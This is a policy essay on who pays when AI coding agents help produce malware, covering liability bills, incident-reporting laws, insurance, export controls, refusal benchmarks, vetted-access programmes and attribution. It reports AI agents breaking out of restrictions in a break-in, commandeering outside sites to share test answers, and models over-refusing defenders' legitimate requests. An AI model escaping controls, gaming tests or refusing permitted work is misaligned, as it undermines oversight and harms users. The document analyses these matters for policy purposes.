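The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors their products make while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using them to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documents about the model and tell professionals about its known weaknesses, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The bill would make little difference to malware claims, because most victims are strangers to the user and a security consultant may not count as a professional under the bill. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

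An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would have limited developers' liability for disasters that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had published its safety reports would have been liable only if it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The protection would have applied only to the largest losses, so a victim with smaller losses, such as the dental practice, could have sued as before. Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which deals with reporting and audits.

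Federal law could also limit liability by overriding state law. Ball's (2025) model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, combines transparency duties for developers with a three-year national "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of state AI rules. Its stated aims include reinforcing the common law, so it seems to target new state regulation rather than ordinary negligence claims. An override that reached state tort law would be a much bigger change, since the dental practice's claim depends on that law. The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) accuses AI companies of using their own warnings of catastrophe to seek such exemptions. The AI LEAD Act is milder. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could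 keep stronger protections.

The liability proposals that followed the Hugging Face break-in, including the Hawley–Murphy bill, would mostly help claimants. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026).

### The case for existing liability law

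Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes any safe harbour for AI developers. He said in September 2026 that the government would not become a "liability shield" for them. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent said that AI companies were warning of a 10% chance of extinction and asking the government to take over the liability, which he thought would be good for their business and bad for the public. He also said that they could slow down whenever they liked, and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

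David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, makes a similar argument. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for help in slowing AI development together. The Next Web's *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks replied that they were free to slow down without an antitrust exemption, and that they should stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the two companies.

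Liability has an advantage over rules because a developer that must pay for harm has to consider dangers no official has listed. But this works only if the developer would have to pay. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes researcher Ben Hayum as saying it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm at all. If Bessent and Sacks want liability to replace regulation, they probably need Congress to change liability law first.

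People can also support both liability and regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but objects to presenting liability as a reason to have no rules. Carmakers, for example, have to meet safety standards and can also face lawsuits when their cars injure someone.

The administration has asked for more than lawsuits. On 9 October 2026 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure of the false police tip. The task force threatened consequences for delay but did not specify them. Requiring immediate disclosure is a sensible rule, but existing AI statutes do not seem to impose it for most incidents.

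### Voluntary testing and export controls

Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to pursue AI-enabled hacking and sets up a voluntary framework for testing powerful models. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), officials had until 1 August 2026 to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before the public does so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

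The order promises little protection to developers who take part. According to Latham & Watkins, it leaves open whether officials could later bring an enforcement action using information about weaknesses that a company had submitted to a related government clearinghouse. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to share less.

Klonick (2026) writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the administration used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. These controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners, and a developer can hardly keep foreigners out of a service open to anyone online. Rep. Lieu's office attributes the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

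Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks export controls already work as a "kill switch" for frontier models and raise serious due-process problems. Supporters of safety rules can use this to argue for legislation, because with a published standard a developer would know what it had to fix and could challenge a decision in court. Neither the order nor the export controls compensate anyone whose computer an agent has damaged.

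### Why most incidents fall outside the reporting laws

Regulators need to hear about failures before they can write good rules. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows that this definition covers little.

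It has four categories, three of which require actual harm. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophe counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The dental practice's loss is far below $1 billion, and the $10 million card theft in the earlier example would be 1% of that amount.

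The remaining category applies even if nobody is injured. It covers cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face break-in arguably satisfies the first two elements. The agents got past their restrictions, although it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception. The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest to show, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Even a company that must report has to provide little more than a date and a short summary.

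Developers could keep other incidents besides the break-in to themselves. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May 2026 to share test answers, and OpenAI said nothing about either incident until outside researchers found out. Every American state has its own data breach law, but these laws mainly require the business that held the stolen data to notify the people affected. In case 4 that business is the retailer, so the developer may have no duty to report anything.

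Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when no harm results, including in models used only internally. To limit the burden, they would let companies report most incidents periodically and in confidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would partly achieve this by requiring large developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require them to keep forensic records and be able to shut their systems down. Penalties for violating the bill's requirements would be up to $20 million a day. A safe harbour depends on incident reports because certifiers need to know about failures to judge which safeguards work.

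### How compulsory insurance and a liability cap work together

In the 1950s American electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not cover an accident of unlimited size. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with both problems by capping liability. Today the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise.

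In return for the cap on liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness after a serious release of radiation, because the operator gives up most of its usual defences. The insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims do not have to argue about who was at fault. Insurers can price the coverage because they know the most they could have to pay.

A similar scheme for AI might require ten developers to buy $1 billion of insurance each, and to promise up to $2 billion more each if any of them causes a disaster. If one developer's agent released a program that did $15 billion of damage, that developer's insurer would pay the first $1 billion and all ten developers would contribute $1.4 billion each. If the damage were $50 billion, the scheme would pay $21 billion, and victims would receive 42 cents on the dollar unless Congress added more. Each developer would have good reason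 to care about its rivals' safeguards, although the cap would weaken any pressure from the threat of larger damages.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Allen (2026) takes the proposal seriously but doubts that the nuclear scheme can be copied. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, and an accident at one is a single event. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at once, and officials might struggle to decide which losses belonged to the same accident.

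Allen prefers a federal backstop like the one Congress created for terrorism after 11 September 2001, in which the government shares very large losses with insurers. He would add a certification scheme modelled on the SAFETY Act of 2002, under which the Department of Homeland Security vets anti-terrorism products and limits the seller's liability for an attack to the amount of insurance it requires the seller to carry. The SAFETY Act may be the best existing precedent for this view because it combines advance approval, compulsory insurance and a cap on liability. Another proposal, *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, would combine compulsory insurance for some uses of AI with strict liability for some of the harm, so insurance would pay successful claims rather than replace lawsuits.

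### How insurers treat AI losses

None of these schemes will work if insurers refuse to sell the cover. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined this in a study published on 16 September 2026. They compared the policy wording that insurers file with state regulators with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*).

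Romanosky and Robinson sorted insurers into three groups. Some exclude AI losses. Berkley, for example, filed an exclusion that applies to a client's use of AI, its suppliers' AI and even its public statements about AI. A few insurers, including Munich Re and several start-ups, expressly cover some AI losses. The largest group has policies that do not mention AI. They identified this group by elimination, so they have better evidence that it exists than of how its members would treat a claim. They conclude that policies that do not mention AI may still cover AI losses, but that disputes are more likely.

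These data would not help an insurer much in pricing harm from malware, because there are very few past claims involving coding agents. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 concerned misinformation and deepfakes, leaving at most 114 that could have involved hacking. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 were about intellectual property or the data developers used for training.

Allen is more pessimistic, reporting that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Anthropic told investors in October that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing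 admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

The two studies can be reconciled, because an insurer that files an exclusion can use it but might not. AIG, for example, told regulators that AI claims would probably increase, but said it had no current plan to apply its exclusion. RAND has no figures on how many insurers have adopted the standard industry exclusions. Allen has shown that insurers are preparing to withdraw cover, and RAND's finding suggests that many policyholders do not yet know whether they have it.

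Allen gives two main reasons for insurers' caution. One faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, so insurers could not rely on their usual method of spreading unrelated risks. Insurers also cannot see how a customer uses AI, and the customers running the greatest risks are the most eager to buy. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, adds an actuary's complaint that agents behave unpredictably and leave little record of what they did.

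A malware victim may have better insurance cover than a developer. Stand-alone cyber insurance still generally covers security breaches that involve AI, so the dental practice could claim on its own policy if it had one. However, some policies cover acts by a "user", and an insurer might argue that a runaway agent is not one. Verisk, which drafts much of the industry's standard wording, was also preparing exclusions for AI agents in July. An insurer that has paid its customer can usually sue whoever caused the loss, so insurance replaces lawsuits only if a statute removes that right.

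### Whether a safe harbour would freeze safeguards

Critics object that a protected developer would do only what its certificate requires. The objection is stronger than usual for AI, because the leading models' hacking skill improved sharply between AISI's tests in April and December 2026. A safeguard that satisfied a certifier in the spring could have been inadequate by the winter. Certifiers might also compete for developers' fees by being lenient. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was favorable toward the original bill, but warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify that companies are making an honest effort.

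The July 2026 text of SB 813 called for a minimum standard based on existing law and an advanced one based on the best current practice, both reviewed at least once a year. A legislature could reserve protection for developers that meet the advanced standard. Yearly reviews would still have missed much of the change between April and December, so a certificate should probably apply to one version of a model and lapse when the developer learns of a serious new weakness.

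Offering certified developers a presumption of care instead of immunity would also help, because a developer that ignored a known danger could still lose in court. That seems the best form of the bargain, but it gives companies less of the certainty they wanted. They would have to defend more lawsuits and might decide that certification was not worth the cost.

### The five cases

In case 1, the developer of a certified agent would normally owe the dental practice nothing. If the law gave the developer only a presumption of care, the practice could still win by showing that the developer had known the agent's refusals were failing. Otherwise the practice would depend on its own insurance.

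The developer in case 2 hardly needs protection, but the consultant might want some. A statute could shield security testers who have written consent and store their tools safely, so that she wouldn't have to argue with the hospital over what a careful tester does.

Case 3 best shows the appeal of rules. A regulator could require developers to test whether their agents stop at a password and to report failures, without waiting for a supplier to lose enough money to sue. The supplier would gain little, because the incident falls far below today's reporting thresholds and a safe harbour could remove its already weak claim.

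Compulsory insurance would do the most good in case 4. If the retailer had to insure against harm caused by its agent, shoppers and their banks could collect the $10 million even if the retailer had gone out of business. Specialist insurers already sell policies of that size. An insurer would also have reason to require that an agent that reads strangers' messages have no access to card numbers.

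Safety rules and insurance would do little to help in case 5. A certificate would describe the model as the developer released it, not the copy the user retrained, and a man planning to spy on his former partner will not buy liability insurance. An insurance pool like the nuclear industry's would not help her either, because it would pay only after a disaster.

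## Whether malware can be told apart from legitimate security work

A certifier cannot assess a developer's safeguards, and a jury cannot find the developer careless, without some idea of which requests the agent should have refused. Views on liability divide partly over whether anyone can identify those requests. If a developer can recognise malware and block it without much harm to lawful users, it seems fair to hold the developer liable for failing to do so. But if a thief and a penetration tester send the same request, the developer has to serve both or refuse both. That strengthens the case for punishing only the person who lied about his purpose, or for holding suppliers liable only when they knowingly help. Strict liability depends less on the answer, because the developer pays whether or not it could have recognised the malware.

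Governments faced this problem before AI developers did, when they tried to write export rules for hacking tools.

### Export controls on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its decisions are not binding, and each member writes its own rules. In 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers, because companies were selling surveillance software to oppressive governments that used it to spy on dissidents, as The Christian Science Monitor reported.

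The new term, "intrusion software", meant software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* (2015) explains. The software also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the technical know-how for developing intrusion software and the systems people use to create, deliver or operate it, such as the console from which a police force runs its spyware. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, such as the copy of that spyware on a dissident's phone.

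The definition described what software does, and a penetration tester's software often does the same things. To show a bank that a thief could get past its antivirus program, the tester has to get past it too.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed a rule to bring the 2013 export controls into American law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, according to Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. Security firms objected strongly, partly because they rely on international teams to find and fix flaws. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the Bureau that the wording was vague and too broad and would directly affect his work. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that Britain's version of the controls did not affect fuzzing (feeding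 a program unusual input to see whether it crashes) or the reporting of vulnerabilities, but thought officials could read the American draft as covering both.

The campaign group Privacy International disagreed in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), arguing that the controls did not restrict research into exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), or even their sale. The Bureau published a clarification that June, but Bratus thought it fixed neither the breadth of the controls nor their ambiguity. Privacy International may have read the text more accurately, but a researcher who could be penalized for misreading it would still have good reason to call a lawyer before emailing a colleague abroad.

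The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule in late July, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule that eventually replaced it, records almost 300 comments on the draft. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members instead of rewriting its own rule, and they agreed to changes in December 2017. The new text described the controlled systems more narrowly, as tools for "command and control". It also exempted know-how shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver basic software updates.

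The 2021 rule kept this technical definition but added a broad exception that lets companies export the tools to most countries without a licence. The exception restricts exports to some recipients, including many foreign governments. It also does not apply if the exporter "knows or has reason to know" that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. The rule does not cover already published software.

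Over eight years, the United States moved much of the test from what a program does to who receives it and whether the target's owner has agreed. "Reason to know" is close to a negligence standard, so the rule offers some precedent for expecting suppliers of hacking tools to notice warning signs. But exporters of such tools have far fewer transactions to examine than the developer of a coding agent has. The Bureau counted 980 shipments in 2020 in the existing export categories that the rule affected, while a popular coding agent can receive that many requests in moments.

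### How often agents refuse the right requests

The review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that 11 early models refused only 28.71% of the 473 requests for malicious code in RMCBench, a 2024 test.

Recent coding agents do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a test of four models as coding agents, using 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware or secret monitoring software, and 61 harmless or dual-use prompts, such as running a network scanner or analysing the output of a penetration test. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, for 1,220 runs in all.

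| Model | Malicious requests not refused | Lawful requests not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 3.1% |

Opus 5 was the most helpful to lawful users and also the most likely to help a criminal. Anthropic reported a similar trade-off in June. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more lawful ones. However, a developer cannot assume that every safety improvement will make a model less helpful to lawful users. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 missed the same share of malicious requests, but Mythos 5 failed a third as many lawful users.

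Each group in the test had only 61 prompts, so one changed answer moves a model's score by 1.6 percentage points, and small differences between scores mean little. Anthropic wrote the test, ran it on its own models, and does not say who or what judged the answers. It also ran the test without the extra filters it uses on its public models.

Those filters work in two stages. A small program checks the model's internal activity for signs of a cybersecurity topic, and a separate AI model then decides whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's tests, the filters on Fable 5.1, the public version, flagged essentially every harmful example. They blocked more purely defensive coding than the filters on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, but less than those on the earlier Fable 5. An AI model judged which sessions were defensive. On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to an older model, Opus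 4.8, so the user often gets a weaker answer instead of none.

### What happens to defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of these requests overall: 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. They refused most often on some of the students' most important work, rejecting 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.

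Models refused the students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned an authorised role or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the same tasks, refusals fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to treat a claim of permission as a trick, since attackers often make such claims.

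The study has limits as evidence about current agents. It tested chat models from 2024, which answered one message at a time. It used software to classify the replies by searching for typical phrases, and it counted vague answers as refusals. It included no malicious requests, so it measures how often the models refused legitimate requests but not how often they complied with malicious ones.

Newer models may make the opposite mistake and trust users too readily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission it could not verify. Neither habit solves the problem, because an honest consultant and a liar can make the same claim.

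Filters still interrupt research by agents. In *MobileCybench* (2026), researchers set five agents to find vulnerabilities in mobile apps and checked the 471 available transcripts for refusals. Filters blocked two agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code in a total of 66 runs. The agent using Opus 5 was blocked in 42 runs. Of those, 31 ended with the block, though the agent still triggered a vulnerability in 7 of the 42. The other Claude agent was blocked in 21 of the 52 runs where it acted as a malicious app on the phone, but in only 3 of the 44 where it acted as a remote attacker. None of these runs put anyone in danger, but Anthropic restricts some of this work on purpose, so not all the blocks were mistakes under its own rules.

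### Judging the request or the person

Those rules show where a developer can draw a line based on the request alone. Anthropic published them when it made Fable 5 available again after the June 2026 export controls. They sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Writing, improving or debugging malware is prohibited, while taking malware apart to see how it works is benign. An analyst may ask what a ransomware sample does, but she may not ask for help repairing it to run in her laboratory.

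Penetration testing and password attacks fall in between, under "high-risk dual use". Anthropic accepts that security professionals do both every day, and that only who is asking and with what permission separates the lawful version from the crime. Fable 5 was meant to block them anyway until Anthropic had a better way to limit access to people it trusted. It also blocked many requests that looked fairly harmless, to leave a "safety margin". The consultant in case 2 would probably have been refused under these rules.

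*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of the requester's stated purpose. A developer would consider how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, and how technically difficult the work is. It would weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests.

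This framework works well at the extremes. Few defenders need a program that encrypts a stranger's files and displays a ransom demand, so a developer can refuse to write one whatever reason the requester gives. A password tester is simple, and honest people often ask for one, so a developer might write it for anybody. The consultant would then get her program, but so would a burglar, whom the framework doesn't detect. The framework does give the developer a reason to decide that the benefit to honest users outweighs the harm of helping the burglar, and a court could review that judgment.

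### Why a good filter mostly blocks lawful users

Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. The filter would block 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones.

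The filter blocks 950 malicious requests and misses 50. It also blocks 2% of the 999,000 lawful requests, or 19,980, which is about 21 lawful requests for every malicious one. A penetration tester who sends 50 lawful requests a day would have about one blocked each day.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common malicious requests are. With 10,000 malicious requests instead of 1,000, about a third of the blocked requests would be malicious. In the original example, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop only another 40 malicious requests, while cutting the share of lawful requests wrongly blocked from 2% to 0.2% would spare nearly 18,000 of them. Those 40 could still matter a great deal if one of them produced malware that shut down a hospital.

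The filter could pass Learned Hand's test even though most of its blocks are wrong. If each wrongful block wastes $20 of someone's time, the total cost is about $400,000, and the filter is worth having if the malicious requests it stops would have caused an average of more than about $420 of damage each. The break-even figure rises to about $10,500 if each wrongful block instead costs a tester half a day, say $500, and to about $105,000 if nine in ten blocked criminals also get the same program elsewhere. The filter could therefore be reasonable for ransomware or new exploits but unreasonable for simple tools that anyone can download.

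The example also bears on whether an unread automated warning counts as the company's knowledge, which is unsettled. More than 95% of these warnings would concern lawful requests, so a single warning is weak evidence that the company knew of a crime. Reading them all would take about 3,500 hours at ten minutes each, or roughly two people's work for a year. A company could afford that if the million requests arrived over a year, but hardly if they arrived every day. A developer could reasonably have staff read the worst cases first, such as an account with repeated warnings or a conversation that mentions extortion.

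### Access for vetted professionals

Developers have begun to check the person as well as the request. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people willing to prove more about themselves. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

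Applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI also considers their identity, the risks, and whether they are likely to strengthen security more widely. Individuals have to show government identification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September they have also needed a physical security key to log in. This makes it harder for a criminal to use a stolen account.

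Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. As updated in October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

"Defense Access" is for work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply with a photo identity document and may also need to provide a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. "Red Team Access" covers penetration testing and writing attack tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must attest to background checks and controls on their devices and networks. Testing firms must also supply evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. "Specialized Access" is for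 testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

The consultant in case 2 would find these conditions demanding. As an individual, she could get only Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. If she applied as a small firm without an accreditation or a public credit, she would need a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. She would then need separate approval to work for clients. The conditions keep out impostors but also favour large firms over people who work alone.

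Anthropic's checks establish that a user is a real security professional, but they do not show that she has permission for a particular test, and security professionals occasionally commit crimes. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and it may ask a small testing firm for a past contract or client reference. But the published requirements do not involve Anthropic asking each client whether it agreed.

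### How identity checks could shift responsibility

A vetted user who lies is easier to sue and prosecute than an anonymous one, because the victim knows whom to sue and prosecutors can use the false statement as evidence of intent. The developer can argue that it behaved reasonably by relying on a checked identity and a promise to test only with permission. American law already makes its exceptions for security testing depend on permission, so it makes sense to put the risk of a false claim on the person who made it.

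Vetting can also increase the developer's legal risk. Most participants must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse. If a vetted firm began attacking a hospital and the logs made this obvious, the developer could not claim ignorance as easily as Cox, which might not know who was using a household's internet connection. American courts sometimes hold that someone who undertakes to protect others must do so carefully. A developer that advertises its checks and then approves forged certificates could therefore be at greater legal risk than one that promised less.

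The identity check should therefore shift responsibility to the user only for what she concealed. If the developer verified the consultant properly and she misused the agent without leaving obvious signs, she should bear the loss. If the developer saw signs of misuse and left her access on, it should share the loss.

### What a standard of reasonable care can require

The evidence supports holding developers to a fairly demanding standard on plain requests for malware. Anthropic's four models refused between 84% and 91% of malicious requests before any filter was applied, and the two Mythos models did so while completing at least 98% of the lawful ones. A developer whose agent writes ransomware for most people who ask would struggle to explain why its agent could not match these results. A single failure proves much less, since even the best of these models failed to refuse nearly one malicious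 request in ten. The dental practice in case 1 would need to show how the agent usually behaved, or that the developer ignored a weakness it knew about.

A court should look at both how often the agent helps with malware and how often it refuses legitimate security work. A developer can achieve a perfect refusal rate on malware by making the agent refuse everything, while a claimant who counts only the attacks the agent missed can make any developer look careless. Both figures should come from the same version of the agent, with the safeguards its customers had, and should preferably be measured by someone other than the developer.

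With a dual-use request, such as one for a password tester, the developer cannot tell whether a client has consented to the test, and the law should not expect it to guess correctly. The law can reasonably expect the developer to match its checks to the danger, with few or none for a simple tool that is easy to find, and proof of identity and closer monitoring for help in breaking into well-defended systems. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes of this kind, a developer that offers equally dangerous abilities to anonymous customers will have to explain why it has no such programme. A small company could answer that it cannot afford a verification department, but it could also leave out the most dangerous features.

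This difficulty does not excuse the developer in case 3, because a safeguard that stops the agent at the supplier's password can work without any knowledge of the user's motives. The same is true in case 4, where the retailer's agent could refuse to send card numbers to an unfamiliar address, no matter who appeared to be asking.

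## Whether harm can be traced and anyone can be made to pay

A developer whose safeguards fall far below that standard will still pay nothing if the victim cannot connect its agent to the attack. The dental practice in case 1 has a locked server and a ransom note, and neither shows what wrote the program. The practice would have to find out which agent did, and show that the extortionist could not have carried out the attack without it. It would then need a defendant who has money and whom a court can reach. Evidence on one point is often useless for the others. Proof that criminals in general use AI, for example, does not identify the agent this extortionist used.

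### Reports of AI-written malware in use

The most detailed cases come from AI developers, because they can read what their users asked for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain who used its model Claude to build ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. Anthropic had the account's records, so there is little doubt that Claude was involved. Anthropic also inferred that the seller did not appear able to write encryption code or fix faults without help, but a person who asks for help with everything may just be saving time. Anthropic names no victim of this ransomware.

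Another criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack possibly 17 or more organisations in a month. He stole their data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In his standing instructions to the agent, he claimed to be an authorised security tester.

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the work, mostly with existing open-source tools and little custom malware. It based both judgments on its own records and published no technical traces that outsiders could have used to check them.

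In their reports, developers cover only the misuse they detect on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that its cases are not typical, because the company chose the most notable and novel ones. These reports show what some criminals have done with agents, but not how many criminals use agents this way or what share of malware comes from agents.

VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling hacked Linux servers, shows that finished malware may reveal little about how it was made. Analysts at Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, first attributed it to several highly skilled developers. They changed their minds after its author left a folder open on a server. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the folder held source code, plans for three imaginary teams, and instruction files generated by TRAE, a commercial coding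 tool with a built-in AI agent. The plans set out 30 weeks of work, but a test record showed more than 88,000 lines of code one week after the project began.

The code followed the written plans so closely that the analysts had little doubt an agent had worked from them. They also gave the plans to an agent in the same tool, and it produced similar code. In January they said only that one person had "likely" directed the work, but Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), published that March, states this as fact. Neither report identifies the model that ran inside the coding tool, so a victim would know to approach the tool's maker but might miss a separate company that supplied the model.

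Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a wider view of attacks than any developer. On 24 November it said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models through a break-in. The attacks exploited only known weaknesses, and the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, only more speed and persistence at a lower cost. It gave no figures and, in Martin's account, did not explain how victims had recognised the frameworks, though it called them noisy and easy to detect. The same framework can run on different models, so recognising it does not identify which developer's model was used.

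Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to find old, unpatched weaknesses.

### How much AI helps attackers

Controlled studies give a better idea of what attackers could have done without AI, but none of those described here measures how much AI helps someone write working malware.

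The largest randomised trial among them, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, tested intrusion skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain them. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Refusals hindered half of those using AI, and 40% of those hindered needed at least three follow-up requests.

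That result was soon out of date. The participants had used the models as chatbots, and in a follow-up the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two models from early 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. No novices took part, so the follow-up measured what the agent can do, not how much it helps a novice. But a novice who can install the agent and type a plain request would probably get much the same result, at least against systems that nobody is defending.

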